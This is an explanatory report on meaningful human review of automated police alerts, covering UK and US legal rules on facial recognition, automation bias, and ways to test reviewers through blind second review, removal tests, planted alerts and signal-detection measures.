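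The "draws strongly" test would be difficult to apply to a police force. In the Western Australian trial of live facial recognition, about 97% of alerts were correct. An officer who checked every alert carefully would have accepted about 97 out of 100, while one who checked nothing would have accepted all 100. Their acceptance rates would be almost the same, so a court would have to examine what the officers did with the wrong alerts. A high acceptance rate is more suspicious when most of a tool's alerts are wrong. If only 15% of pistol alerts involve illegal guns and the analyst forwards 95% of all pistol alerts, the score probably determines the decision.

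### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

New UK rules on automated police decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced parts of the Data Protection Act 2018. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on someone.

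Under the statute, anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can declare by regulation that particular cases do or do not qualify. The statute does not list what makes involvement meaningful, nor does it expressly require that the reviewer have enough time or be able to see which features produced a score. Two forces could therefore use the same tool but review its output very differently, and each could claim to comply until a court or minister decides otherwise.

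Police could previously take a significant decision by solely automated means only if the law required or authorised it, according to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. That restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies a person, and explicit consent can replace legal authority. For other data, police may automate a significant decision if they provide safeguards. Police must inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if the person asks for it.

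Police can avoid these safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation. The permitted reasons include preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting crime, which is most of what police do, although the government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes them as limited. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

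The human review may therefore come after the decision. Suppose software adds a car to a list of vehicles to stop because of its unusual journeys, without anyone checking the entry first. If adding the car counts as a significant decision, the force could rely on the exemption, stop the driver that evening and review the entry the next morning. Removing the car from the list at that point would only prevent further stops.

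The exemption still has a sensible purpose, because a force that had to notify a suspected trafficker before acting might lose the evidence and put victims in danger. It also does not let software arrest anybody, since an officer must separately have reasonable grounds. It matters most for steps such as adding somebody to a list or ranking them for attention, which people are least likely to discover and challenge.

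### The UK's planned law on facial recognition

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition because the force's revised policy placed sufficient legal constraints on the technology. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the case. In February 2024 the system had matched Thompson to a watchlist image of his brother. Officers stopped him, questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

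The ruling concerned the policy, not how well each officer had reviewed the match. Brothers often look alike, so a match between two brothers is a reason to check identity by some means other than the face. Thompson's case also shows that an innocent person can be threatened with arrest during the check meant to clear him.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law specifically on police facial recognition. Police would have to show that a deployment was proportionate and based on intelligence, and that they had grounds to believe wanted people might be in the area, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). The tools would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new regulator would combine and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Society for Computers & Law's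 *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes a regulator that could pause deployments and would advise on a code of practice. The measures reported so far don't include a rule on how an officer should review a match or what other evidence the officer needs before linking it to a case, though the code could include one. Respondents to the public consultation asked for specialised training on misidentifications.

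Before the announcement, *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, by Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, had urged ministers to put such rules in the code. It argued that requiring a "human in the loop" is not enough if officers find it hard to disagree with the software. It cited research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who found that when officers disagreed about a live match, they usually decided to trust the software and try to stop the person.

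Oswald and colleagues also wanted the law to regulate police activities rather than a closed list of technologies. This would matter for tools that track clothing or infer criminal intent without recognising a face. A law that covers only facial recognition would not protect the pistol seller, whose face does not appear in the advert.

### American limits on arrests after a match

In the US, the most detailed rules come from a settlement with the city of Detroit. Its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a frame of security video to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a photo line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

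Under the settlement of June 2024, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result followed by a line-up. Before they put a person found by a face search into a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence connecting that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers, review older cases in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant, and pay Williams $300,000. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

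The line-up rule makes the settlement much stronger than a simple ban on arrests based on a match alone. Under a simple ban, police could show the match to a witness and count the witness's agreement as the second piece of evidence, although the witness may only have noticed the same resemblance that produced the match. In Dillon's case, the restaurant worker's choice might have satisfied a simple ban, but Detroit's rules would have required Jacksonville Beach police to have other evidence before holding the line-up.

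Several states have simpler limits on the use of face matches. In Washington and Alabama, police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires additional, independently obtained evidence. A court could interpret this to exclude a line-up that police held only because of the match. Virginia bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, but a defendant can use a match as evidence of innocence.

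Washington also requires "meaningful human review" when public bodies use facial recognition to make decisions with serious effects, including criminal justice decisions. It defines this as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Washington's law specifies who must review a decision more clearly than the UK statute does, but it does not require a minimum amount of time or evidence.

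The limits on probable cause apply to arrests and warrants, not to opening a case or adding someone to one. This is easy to justify for a brief check, since a lead that police could not investigate would be useless. But police can watch someone for months after a match without making an arrest, and the limits would offer little protection then. The limits also do not cover most other tools that send alerts. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's arrest in Texas began with a request linked to travel surveillance, so a law on face matches would not have helped him.

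### Awareness of automation bias without a remedy

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise the Act because it requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't explain how anyone should prevent it. A company might put a warning on the screen and assume it has complied. But a reviewer with 200 matches to clear in a morning could read the warning, believe it and still accept the software's result.

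Another problem is that the duty falls on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The police force controls many of the other causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and whether an officer gets into trouble for overriding the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read to give the force a share of the duty, because it requires the force to provide competent and well-supported staff. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

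Enforcement would be difficult too. Since a single wrong approval does not prove bias, an investigator would usually need records of many decisions, or an expert who could examine the officers' working conditions. Suppose the log shows that an officer approved 40 matches in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each. That would support a claim of inattention but not prove that the officer would have decided differently with more time.

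After an identity match, police can often establish later who the person was. An alert about "suspicious" travel cannot be checked this way, because people can disagree about whether a journey was suspicious even after they learn its purpose. A court would therefore struggle to show that deferring to the tool had led to the wrong result.

Article 14's wording has a reasonable defence, part of which comes from Laux and Ruschemeier. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and how to reduce it, so a statute that required a particular remedy might force police to use something ineffective. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a court could hold that an ignored warning does not meet that requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research, so that the required measures can change with the evidence.

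They also warn that efforts to prevent automation bias could make people reject good advice. The AI Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider may find it safer to design a tool that encourages officers to override it. This may be better for an innocent man on a candidate list, but it could be disastrous if an officer rejects a correct match for a missing child.

### The legal risk of discarding a correct alert

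These rules on automated decisions give little help to a victim whose case police wrongly ignored, because they protect the person a decision harms, usually a suspect. If an analyst closes the pistol alert unread and somebody later dies, that person's family would have to rely on other law.

Some of the legal requirements on the reviewer come from human rights law. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled for two women whom John Worboys, a London taxi driver, had drugged and sexually assaulted. It held that serious failures in the investigation of such violence can breach the victims' rights, even if the force's policies were adequate. Among other failings, the Metropolitan Police had not made proper use of its intelligence while Worboys continued to attack women.

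The women's case did not involve a software alert, so it is unclear how a court would treat an analyst who ignored one. Ignoring a hash match that identifies a child in danger would be much harder to excuse than ignoring a weak score for an advert. A force would also be in a better position if it had recorded why the analyst discarded the alert. The threat of such claims gives police a reason to take alerts seriously, but it could also encourage them to open weak cases to avoid blame.

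### Whether human review legitimises bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee public-sector algorithms and makes two broader criticisms. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the promise of human oversight gives governments and suppliers an excuse to use tools that aren't good enough to use, and lets them blame the person who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

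Thames Valley Police cited its officers' assessment of the images when it denied racial profiling in Alvi Choudhury's case, and the UK government cites human review when it says that facial recognition is not automated decision-making. Human review may protect people, but neither statement contains evidence of how many errors it catches.

The passenger-data figures are good evidence against Green's first objection. Reviewers rejected at least five out of six matches, so without the reviewers the police would have received many more innocent people's names. The figures also partly support his second objection, because a government can cite this filtering as proof that the system is safe, even though the software was wrong about most of the people it flagged and staff had to examine their travel records to find this out.

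Another reason for human review, apart from accuracy, is that it keeps a person responsible for the decision. A court can question an officer about an arrest in a way it can't question a similarity score, and the officer can be disciplined for ignoring an alibi. But holding the officer responsible is unfair if the force gives them too little time or information to reach a different conclusion from the system's.

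Green wants a public body to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public, or its representatives, would then have to approve this before the body could adopt the tool. He does not propose letting the software decide alone. For the pistol tool, the force would have to show that analysts can use it to tell dealers from collectors, not merely that an analyst sees every alert.

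The UK's planned bias tests would examine the technology, but Green also wants to examine the people who use it. The main objection to such testing is cost. Interviewees told Oswald and colleagues that a rigorous evaluation could take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to accept the supplier's assurances instead. Oswald and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could pool resources so that 43 forces do not each have to pay for the same test.

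## Safeguards and how to test them

A force that followed Green's advice would have to show that its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes without rejecting its correct alerts. It can change what reviewers see, when they see it and what they must write down, then measure whether their decisions improve. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on serving police officers, so much of the evidence comes from forensic laboratories, paid volunteers and other fields.

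### What investigators and communities want

*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* reports interviews with 12 investigators from three teams at a UK law enforcement agency that was getting a new tool to detect one type of crime. The agency did not allow recordings, so the findings come from interviewers' notes. The investigators complained about enormous volumes of data and an existing tool that produced many false positives. They wanted speed, but one preferred a slower tool if it was more accurate. They also asked for a summary of the reasons for each result, with a few key items they could check. Some wanted a confidence score, and one wanted the tool to mark uncertain results as uncertain.

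The investigators wanted people to interpret context, check the tool's output and make the final decision. One wanted to be able to decide manually, whatever the tool predicted. The investigators accepted automation to narrow down the data, partly because it would reduce their exposure to distressing material.

These requests are a good guide to what investigators will use, but not to what will make them more accurate. A confidence score, for example, can increase trust without improving decisions. The prototype's developers also trained several models for each category so that the system would not miss a crime, and the investigators may not have noticed that this can increase false alerts. If three independent models each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items, and one flag is enough for an alert, the system will wrongly flag about 6% of them.

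Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, asked a wider group of 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics which uses of AI were acceptable. The group spent a day discussing 13 uses, with a focus on racial bias. In small groups, they rated each use as low, medium or unacceptable risk.

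Three of the five groups that rated AI advice on whether to pursue an investigation called it unacceptable, and the other two called it a medium risk. Their example was a Kent Police tool that estimates how likely police are to solve a reported crime. It learns from past investigations, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort police put into similar cases. The ratings do not apply directly to a tool that proposes new cases, because a mistake by the Kent tool mainly harms a victim whose case police drop, whereas a wrong alert mainly harms a suspect.

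All three groups that rated live facial recognition called it a medium risk. Their conditions for its use included limiting it to seriously harmful crimes and checking watchlists for bias. Participants generally accepted tools that added information and objected to tools that might replace an officer's judgement. They also asked how a "human in the loop" would work in practice, and whether AI saves any time if somebody has to check everything.

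Most participants came through networks connected to a national plan to improve policing for Black people, so they were already willing to work with the police. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that citing their results to support adopting a technology would misuse the work.

### Judging the item before seeing the tool's answer

A facial recognition operator could write down the age, scars and ear shape visible in the probe image before opening the candidate list. This is meant to reduce over-reliance, because an operator who has written "no scar" will find it harder to overlook a scar on a candidate's face.

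A fingerprint case shows why it matters to examine the evidence before seeing a suggested match. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after a database search returned his print as a candidate. He spent two weeks in custody. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had begun to read features of Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one from Madrid. The FBI changed its procedure so that examiners document the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

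In an experiment outside policing, cited in *Towards User-Centred Design*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system made participants less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging the case themselves.

Having people judge before they see the system's answer is only a partial safeguard. Everyone in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues did this, yet they still gave up their own correct answer in about 40% of the disagreements where the system was wrong. They also rejected many of its correct answers. People may defend an answer they have already given, so with a very accurate tool, the correct matches lost to this safeguard could outnumber the wrong ones it prevents.

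It is also harder to apply to alerts that nobody requested. If the pistol analyst's queue contains only adverts that scored above 0.70, the analyst knows before reading an advert that the tool flagged it. The force could mix in some adverts that scored lower. If one advert in five were unflagged, the analyst would have 25% more to read, but the force would learn something about the illegal guns that the tool misses. Illegal guns are probably so rare among the unflagged adverts that the force would need a large sample to find any.

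### Hiding scores and releasing information in stages

To stop reviewers from treating a precise number as proof, a force can hide the score until the reviewer has decided, or replace it with a broad band. The investigators who wanted a confidence score would lose something they asked for, although *Towards User-Centred Design* suggests that the score could be given in words from the "probability yardstick". UK intelligence analysts use this scale, which runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain".

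Verbal labels help only if they describe how often similar alerts turn out to be right. A developer who treated the pistol advert's score of 0.81 as a probability would label the advert "highly likely" to involve an illegal gun. But only about 15% of earlier alerts with similar scores involved one, which is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. The force could instead show the analyst that 12 of the last 80 similar alerts were right. Broad bands also hide differences between scores, because an analyst who sees only "above 0.70" will treat a score of 0.71 like one of 0.99.

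The evidence for hiding scores is fairly weak. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, random scores changed people's judgements of how similar two faces were, but not whom they accused. The evidence for hiding the order of a candidate list is better, since working fingerprint examiners favoured whichever print was at the top. But when the right person was in the database, the software in the National Physical Laboratory's test put that person first in 99.9% of searches. Shuffling such a list would discard useful information and force the operator to study every face. Shuffling makes more sense for short lists and poor images, where the ranking is less reliable.

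Police can also withhold some information about the case at first. Somebody comparing two faces does not need to know that a candidate has burglary convictions. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, about half of the participants who chose a candidate chose the man with a criminal record. Some forensic laboratories use a case manager, who knows the whole file and gives each examiner only what the comparison requires. A police force could have an operator compare the images and record a result, then check whether the candidate was free and nearby at the time. The investigating officer would see the criminal record only after that check.

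This arrangement needs an extra person and takes time, and the delay may be unacceptable if a child is missing. The case manager could also hold back a fact that would have cleared somebody. Anything that can exclude a candidate, such as proof that he was in prison at the time, should therefore reach the decision-maker before police act, even if the person comparing the faces never sees it.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first result

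In the Mayfield case, other FBI examiners confirmed the match knowing that a colleague had already made it. A colleague's answer can sway people as much as a computer's, so a second reviewer needs to judge a possible match without knowing the first result. Sending the second reviewer only matches that the first accepted can reveal that result, so the force can also send some that the first rejected.

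Suppose two reviewers each accept 10% of wrong matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 1% of them. But suppose the first reviewer accepts ten out of 100 wrong matches, and six of those ten are lookalikes who would fool almost anyone. The second reviewer will probably accept those six too. Adding more reviewers can't fix this if they all compare the same two photographs.

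Requiring two people to agree can also lose correct matches. If each independently accepts 90% of them, both will accept only 81%. To limit this loss, the force could send disagreements to a third person instead of discarding the match. The AI Act's two-person check bars police from acting on a match that only one person has verified, but it does not require anyone to look again at a match the first person rejected. To check for under-reliance, where people reject correct alerts, a second person could review some discarded alerts without being told the first person's decision.

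The main drawback of a second review is the staff time it takes. A force might reserve it for alerts that could lead to an arrest, a search or a join that several teams will use. Cheshire Constabulary already has two people check face matches independently, but the College of Policing's description includes no figures on how many errors this catches.

### Explanations, training and written reasons

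An explanation might reduce both kinds of error if it helps a reviewer spot the tool's mistakes and understand why a surprising result is correct. But the police experiments are discouraging. Short explanations had no significant effect on Dutch officers' trust, and explanations increased retired officers' trust without improving their decisions.

Some kinds of explanation may still be useful despite these results. An analyst can check a list of the features the tool used, with a link to the advert, whereas a paragraph on why the pistol seller is suspicious only gives the analyst a reason to agree. The list also helps prevent anyone from counting the green cloth twice. The investigators who asked for key items to review wanted something closer to this list. However, it takes time to read, and a list of five features can look complete even if the model also relied on something else.

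*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes research in which 35% of people named proper officer training among the most important factors in regulating facial recognition, behind accuracy at 53%. But general knowledge of AI had no clear effect on how West Point cadets used it. Officers probably need practice on realistic alerts, both right and wrong, with prompt feedback on their answers. This could make them less likely either to accept wrong alerts or to reject right ones, whereas lessons covering only the tool's failures might teach them to distrust it. Training takes staff away from casework, and they will need more training when the tool changes.

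Written reasons make reviewers responsible for a decision they might otherwise pass along. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from outside policing, where volunteers who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. A useful reason for joining an existing investigation would give a detail another officer can check, such as "the cloths have the same stain in the same corner", because "strong resemblance" adds little information beyond the score.

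Accepting the tool's answer should take at least as much work on the form as rejecting it. One investigator was happy to explain any change to the tool's output, but a busy team may not be. The force can require a short reason for either choice. At two minutes each, 200 alerts would take nearly seven hours, so the force might require reasons for every decision to add an alert to an existing investigation or start a new one, but for only a sample of discarded alerts.

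*Towards User-Centred Design* cites an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which participants who corrected a system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy had changed. A force that introduces written corrections should therefore check whether officers have started to reject good alerts.

### The removal test

Before adding a flagged item to an investigation or acting on it, an officer can set aside the tool's score and anything that merely repeats it, then ask what independent evidence still connects the person or item to the offence and whether that evidence would justify the next step. This removal test is meant to reduce over-reliance on the tool and prevent officers from counting the same evidence twice.

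Robert Dillon's case would have failed a test that requires evidence independent of the AI match. The restaurant worker who picked his photograph from a line-up may only have noticed the same resemblance that produced the match, so an officer applying the test would have to set aside both the match and the line-up. According to the ACLU, police used no other evidence to get the warrant.

The New York needle robberies would have passed this test. An investigator who ignored Patternizr's score would still have two reports of a man shoplifting a drill and using a hypodermic needle against an employee. The software found the second report, but that report describes the needle regardless of how well the software links crimes. Setting aside an alert means giving no weight to the tool's score, while still considering what people found by following up the alert.

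For the pistol advert, the analyst crosses out the 0.81 but can still count the familiar wording and the green cloth, once each. That is enough to show the advert to the detectives and perhaps to record a possible link. Searching the new seller's home as part of their case would require much more evidence, such as a matching stain and a payment to their suspect's bank account.

The removal test has to work differently when police open a new case. If one gun advert in 1,000 is illegal, nobody has a reason to investigate a particular advert until the tool flags it. A force that required independent evidence before opening any inquiry would lose most of the tool's benefit and make under-reliance its policy. An alert should therefore justify limited checks on its own, and the officer should apply the test before each more intrusive step. In the pistol case, the officer could look up the deactivation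 certificate because of the alert. Once the certificate proved valid, only the familiar wording remained, which would not justify a search.

Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. In the Braun case, the Seventh Circuit set aside the agent's descriptions of the images and found that the rest of the warrant application was sufficient. But the court left the companies' alerts in, so the application might not have passed the removal test.

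This test resembles the rule that police should corroborate a face match, but it also checks whether the corroboration is independent. None of the police experiments measured whether the test improves decisions. The test also depends on officers being honest about where evidence came from, which is hard when records are poor.

### Provisional links that expire

When the detectives add the second seller to their case, they could record the link as provisional, with the reasons for it and an expiry date 28 days later. Until then, they could use the link to search records and compare photographs, but not as a ground for a warrant or for linking a third seller. The link would lapse on the expiry date unless somebody had added independent evidence and confirmed it.

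A provisional link disappears until someone finds the time to support it, whereas a weak link in an ordinary file stays until someone challenges it, and detectives get used to it. Making links provisional should therefore limit confirmation bias and stop one wrong link from pulling more people into the case.

The drawback is that good links also lapse. Suppose detectives record 100 provisional links, of which 40 are right, and by the deadline they confirm 30 of the right links and three of the wrong ones. The share of links that are right rises from 40% to 91%, but ten right links are lost. The force can reduce this loss by sending a reminder before the deadline and keeping lapsed links in a restricted archive, where a detective with new evidence can revive them. It should also let detectives who are waiting for a laboratory or a phone company extend the deadline, provided they write down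 what they are waiting for.

The 28 days are only an example, and none of the studies of police tools tested an expiry date. A force could test one by comparing teams that use it with teams that don't, counting how many wrong links remain and how many correct ones are lost.

### Tracing a withdrawn alert

A confirmed link may still turn out to be based on a faulty alert. Suppose the supplier of the pistol tool discovers that an update made the software treat any green background as a sign of illegal sales, and withdraws 300 alerts. By then the detectives have linked a third advert to the second one, asked a phone company for the second seller's details and sent his name to a neighbouring force. Deleting the original alert would not undo these actions.

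Each entry in the file needs to record which earlier entries it relies on. An officer can then follow these references from the withdrawn alert to every entry that depends on it, and suspend each one until somebody has applied the removal test. The link to the third advert might be kept because the advert's wording also matches the first seller's. The neighbouring force has to receive a correction and repeat the process in its own files.

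The record should distinguish evidence that police found because of an alert from conclusions that depend on the alert. If a wrong alert leads to a lawful search and officers find a working gun, the gun is still real. But if an officer called the seller "a known trafficker" because of the alert, nothing supports that description once the alert is withdrawn. Without this distinction, a withdrawal could suspend the whole case or have almost no effect on it. The force should also keep the withdrawn alert on record, since it may help the defence at trial.

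Withdrawals can be large, as when Amazon retracted more than a million of its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In Fargo, the police chief did not know for eight months which system had produced the lead on Angela Lipps. If the system's supplier had withdrawn the match during that time, he would not have known that the withdrawal concerned her.

To correct files after an alert is withdrawn, forces need records that regulators have already asked them to keep. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* calls for clear records of what personal information a force uses, where it comes from, how the force uses it and who receives it. Staff can use the recorded source to find the withdrawn alert in the file, and the list of recipients to see who else needs the correction. They would have to enter these details for every alert, although good software could fill in most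 of them.

### Why agreement rates cannot show that review works

If a force's reviewers agree with the tool 95% of the time, that figure alone does not show that they review alerts well. When 95 of every 100 alerts are right, the reviewers may have accepted exactly those 95, or they may have accepted 90 right alerts and all five wrong ones. When only 60 are right, they must have accepted at least 35 of the 40 wrong ones, so their review stops few of the tool's errors.

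Agreement between the investigators and their prototype can also rise without either becoming more accurate. The prototype learns from the investigators' corrections, so if they keep rejecting a kind of alert that is correct, it may stop sending those alerts. Both would then miss the same offences.

To separate good judgement from a habit of accepting, a police force needs to measure the share of right alerts that a reviewer accepts (*H*) and the share of wrong alerts they accept (*F*). From these, the force can calculate the two measures that Howard and colleagues used for face matching, sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*). Here, sensitivity is the ability to tell right alerts from wrong ones, and the criterion is a general tendency to accept or reject alerts.

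A higher *d′* means better judgement. A negative *c* means the reviewer leans towards accepting alerts, and a positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards rejecting them. The table shows four invented reviewers and how often each would agree with a tool whose alerts are right 60% of the time.

| Reviewer | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | *d′* | *c* | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
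| Balanced | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 58% |
| Leans towards accepting | 99% | 40% | 2.58 | −1.04 | 75% |
| Leans towards rejecting | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 | 36% |
| Rubber stamp | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 | 95% |

The first three reviewers are almost equally good at telling right alerts from wrong ones. The reviewer who leans towards accepting may only need clearer instructions about how much evidence a join requires. The rubber-stamping reviewer has the highest agreement rate but cannot tell right alerts from wrong ones, so stricter instructions would make this reviewer reject both alike. This reviewer needs better information, more time or training.

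### Planting alerts with known answers

The force can calculate *H* and *F* only for alerts whose right answer it knows. Real cases take months to end, and nobody finds out the truth about most discarded alerts. It is quicker to plant alerts with known answers among the real ones. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns straight away whether they missed one.

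To test the pistol tool, a supervisor could create an advert from an invented collector with a valid deactivation certificate and give it a score of 0.81. An analyst who proposes adding this seller to the detectives' case has made a false join. The supervisor should also plant adverts that resemble proven illegal sales. If all the planted alerts were false, the reviewer who tends to reject alerts would score highest, catching 99% of the errors, and nobody would notice that the same reviewer also rejects 40% of the correct alerts.

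Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 90%, but the sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard method for shares like this, gives a range for the true rate:

(*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 20 and *k* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of about 70% to 97%. If the unit receives 40 wrong alerts a week, four would get through at a 90% catch rate, but the true number could plausibly be from one to 12.

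Catching 180 of 200 planted errors would narrow the interval to about 85% to 93%, but reviewing 200 alerts at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours of reviewers' time. Small tests are even worse at measuring improvement. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 errors before training and 18 of 20 afterwards, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the training had no effect. Splitting 20 planted errors among ten analysts would give each only two, far too few to judge anyone individually.

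The planted errors also have to be realistic. A toy gun would be too easy to reject, and past mistakes might be too, since the force knows only about the ones someone caught. For face searches, the hardest and most useful tests are close lookalikes. Staff who know that the force plants alerts may check more carefully. That is a benefit if the tests are permanent, but it means a single week of testing would overstate how well staff normally check.

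A planted alert must never lead to police action in the field. An airport screener can reopen a bag in seconds, but an officer who believes a planted alert might knock on someone's door. The system should stop the alert as soon as the reviewer makes a decision, before it enters an intelligence database or leaves the unit. The sellers, photographs and phone numbers in it should all be invented.

Planted alerts do not test whether staff notice what the tool fails to flag. The supervisor could test that by putting an obviously illegal advert with a score of 0.66 on a marketplace page the analyst has to read for another reason. Planted alerts also do not measure how accurate the tool is. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 live face scans, according to Biometric Update, but that figure leaves out wanted people whom the cameras missed. Jorgensen and colleagues recount that the force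 paused its deployments in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people. Essex later revised its procedures and said it was confident enough to resume, Biometric Update reported.

### The records these tests need

To learn from real alerts as well as planted ones, a force needs a record of what the reviewer saw and in what order, what they decided, and what later inquiries established. It also needs the tool's version and threshold, and the same details for discarded alerts. In its 2025 and 2026 audits, the ICO examined whether forces had some of these records.

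South Wales and Gwent had one of the more promising systems. According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the forces assess every retrospective search afterwards and report the statistics to oversight meetings. They could use these assessments to test their reviewers, especially if each one established who the person in the image really was. But the published summary has no figures on reviewers' accuracy, and the ICO refused a request for the full report in September 2025 (ICO, *IC-418086-K1W9*, 2025).

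The ICO gave both forces its highest rating, "high" assurance, but asked them to keep better track of changes to their documents. If a force changes its instructions and cannot later tell which version a reviewer was following, it can't test whether the change helped.

The first five audits produced 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted 93 of them in full and 14 in part. Biometric Update reported that the regulator wants all forces to keep full logs of their facial recognition use, set standards for image quality and develop internal audits. A log of image quality would let a force check whether its reviewers make most of their mistakes on blurred pictures. National rules already require forces to audit 1% of retrospective searches, but many did not or could not show that they had.

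The later audit of the Metropolitan Police made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that staff told auditors they search the Police National Database only if the force's own system returns no match, but that the force had not documented this process properly. Anyone comparing the two databases would need to know the search order, because if the force's own system handles the easy images first, the national database will receive the harder ones and may look worse than it is.

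The Met also did not officially record how many staff completed live facial recognition training, and it did not refresh that training. Without those records, it cannot compare trained reviewers with untrained ones or find out how quickly the benefit of training fades.

Keeping more records creates a privacy problem. The auditors could not confirm that Met investigators followed the rules on how long to keep probe images, and storing every image for future tests would make this worse. A force could instead delete the images on time and keep only the decision, the reason and the outcome. For tests that need photographs, it could use volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did.

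Outcomes also need careful labels, because police action can make a correct alert look wrong. Jorgensen and colleagues describe this problem in tools that predict domestic violence, where a warning looks wrong in the data if police step in and prevent the attack. Similarly, a gun seller might delete his adverts after an officer contacts him, and the force would never find a gun. If the log has only "right" and "wrong", that alert will probably be recorded as wrong, and the analyst who acted on it will look careless. The force needs a third category for alerts it could not resolve, and should calculate its results twice, counting all of those alerts first as right and then as wrong.

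Somebody with authority also has to read the results. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, notes that facial recognition was not always a regular agenda item for the boards that oversee it, and argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that it should be. Unlike an analyst acting alone, a board that learned its reviewers had caught only 60% of planted errors could reduce their workload, require a second review or suspend the tool.
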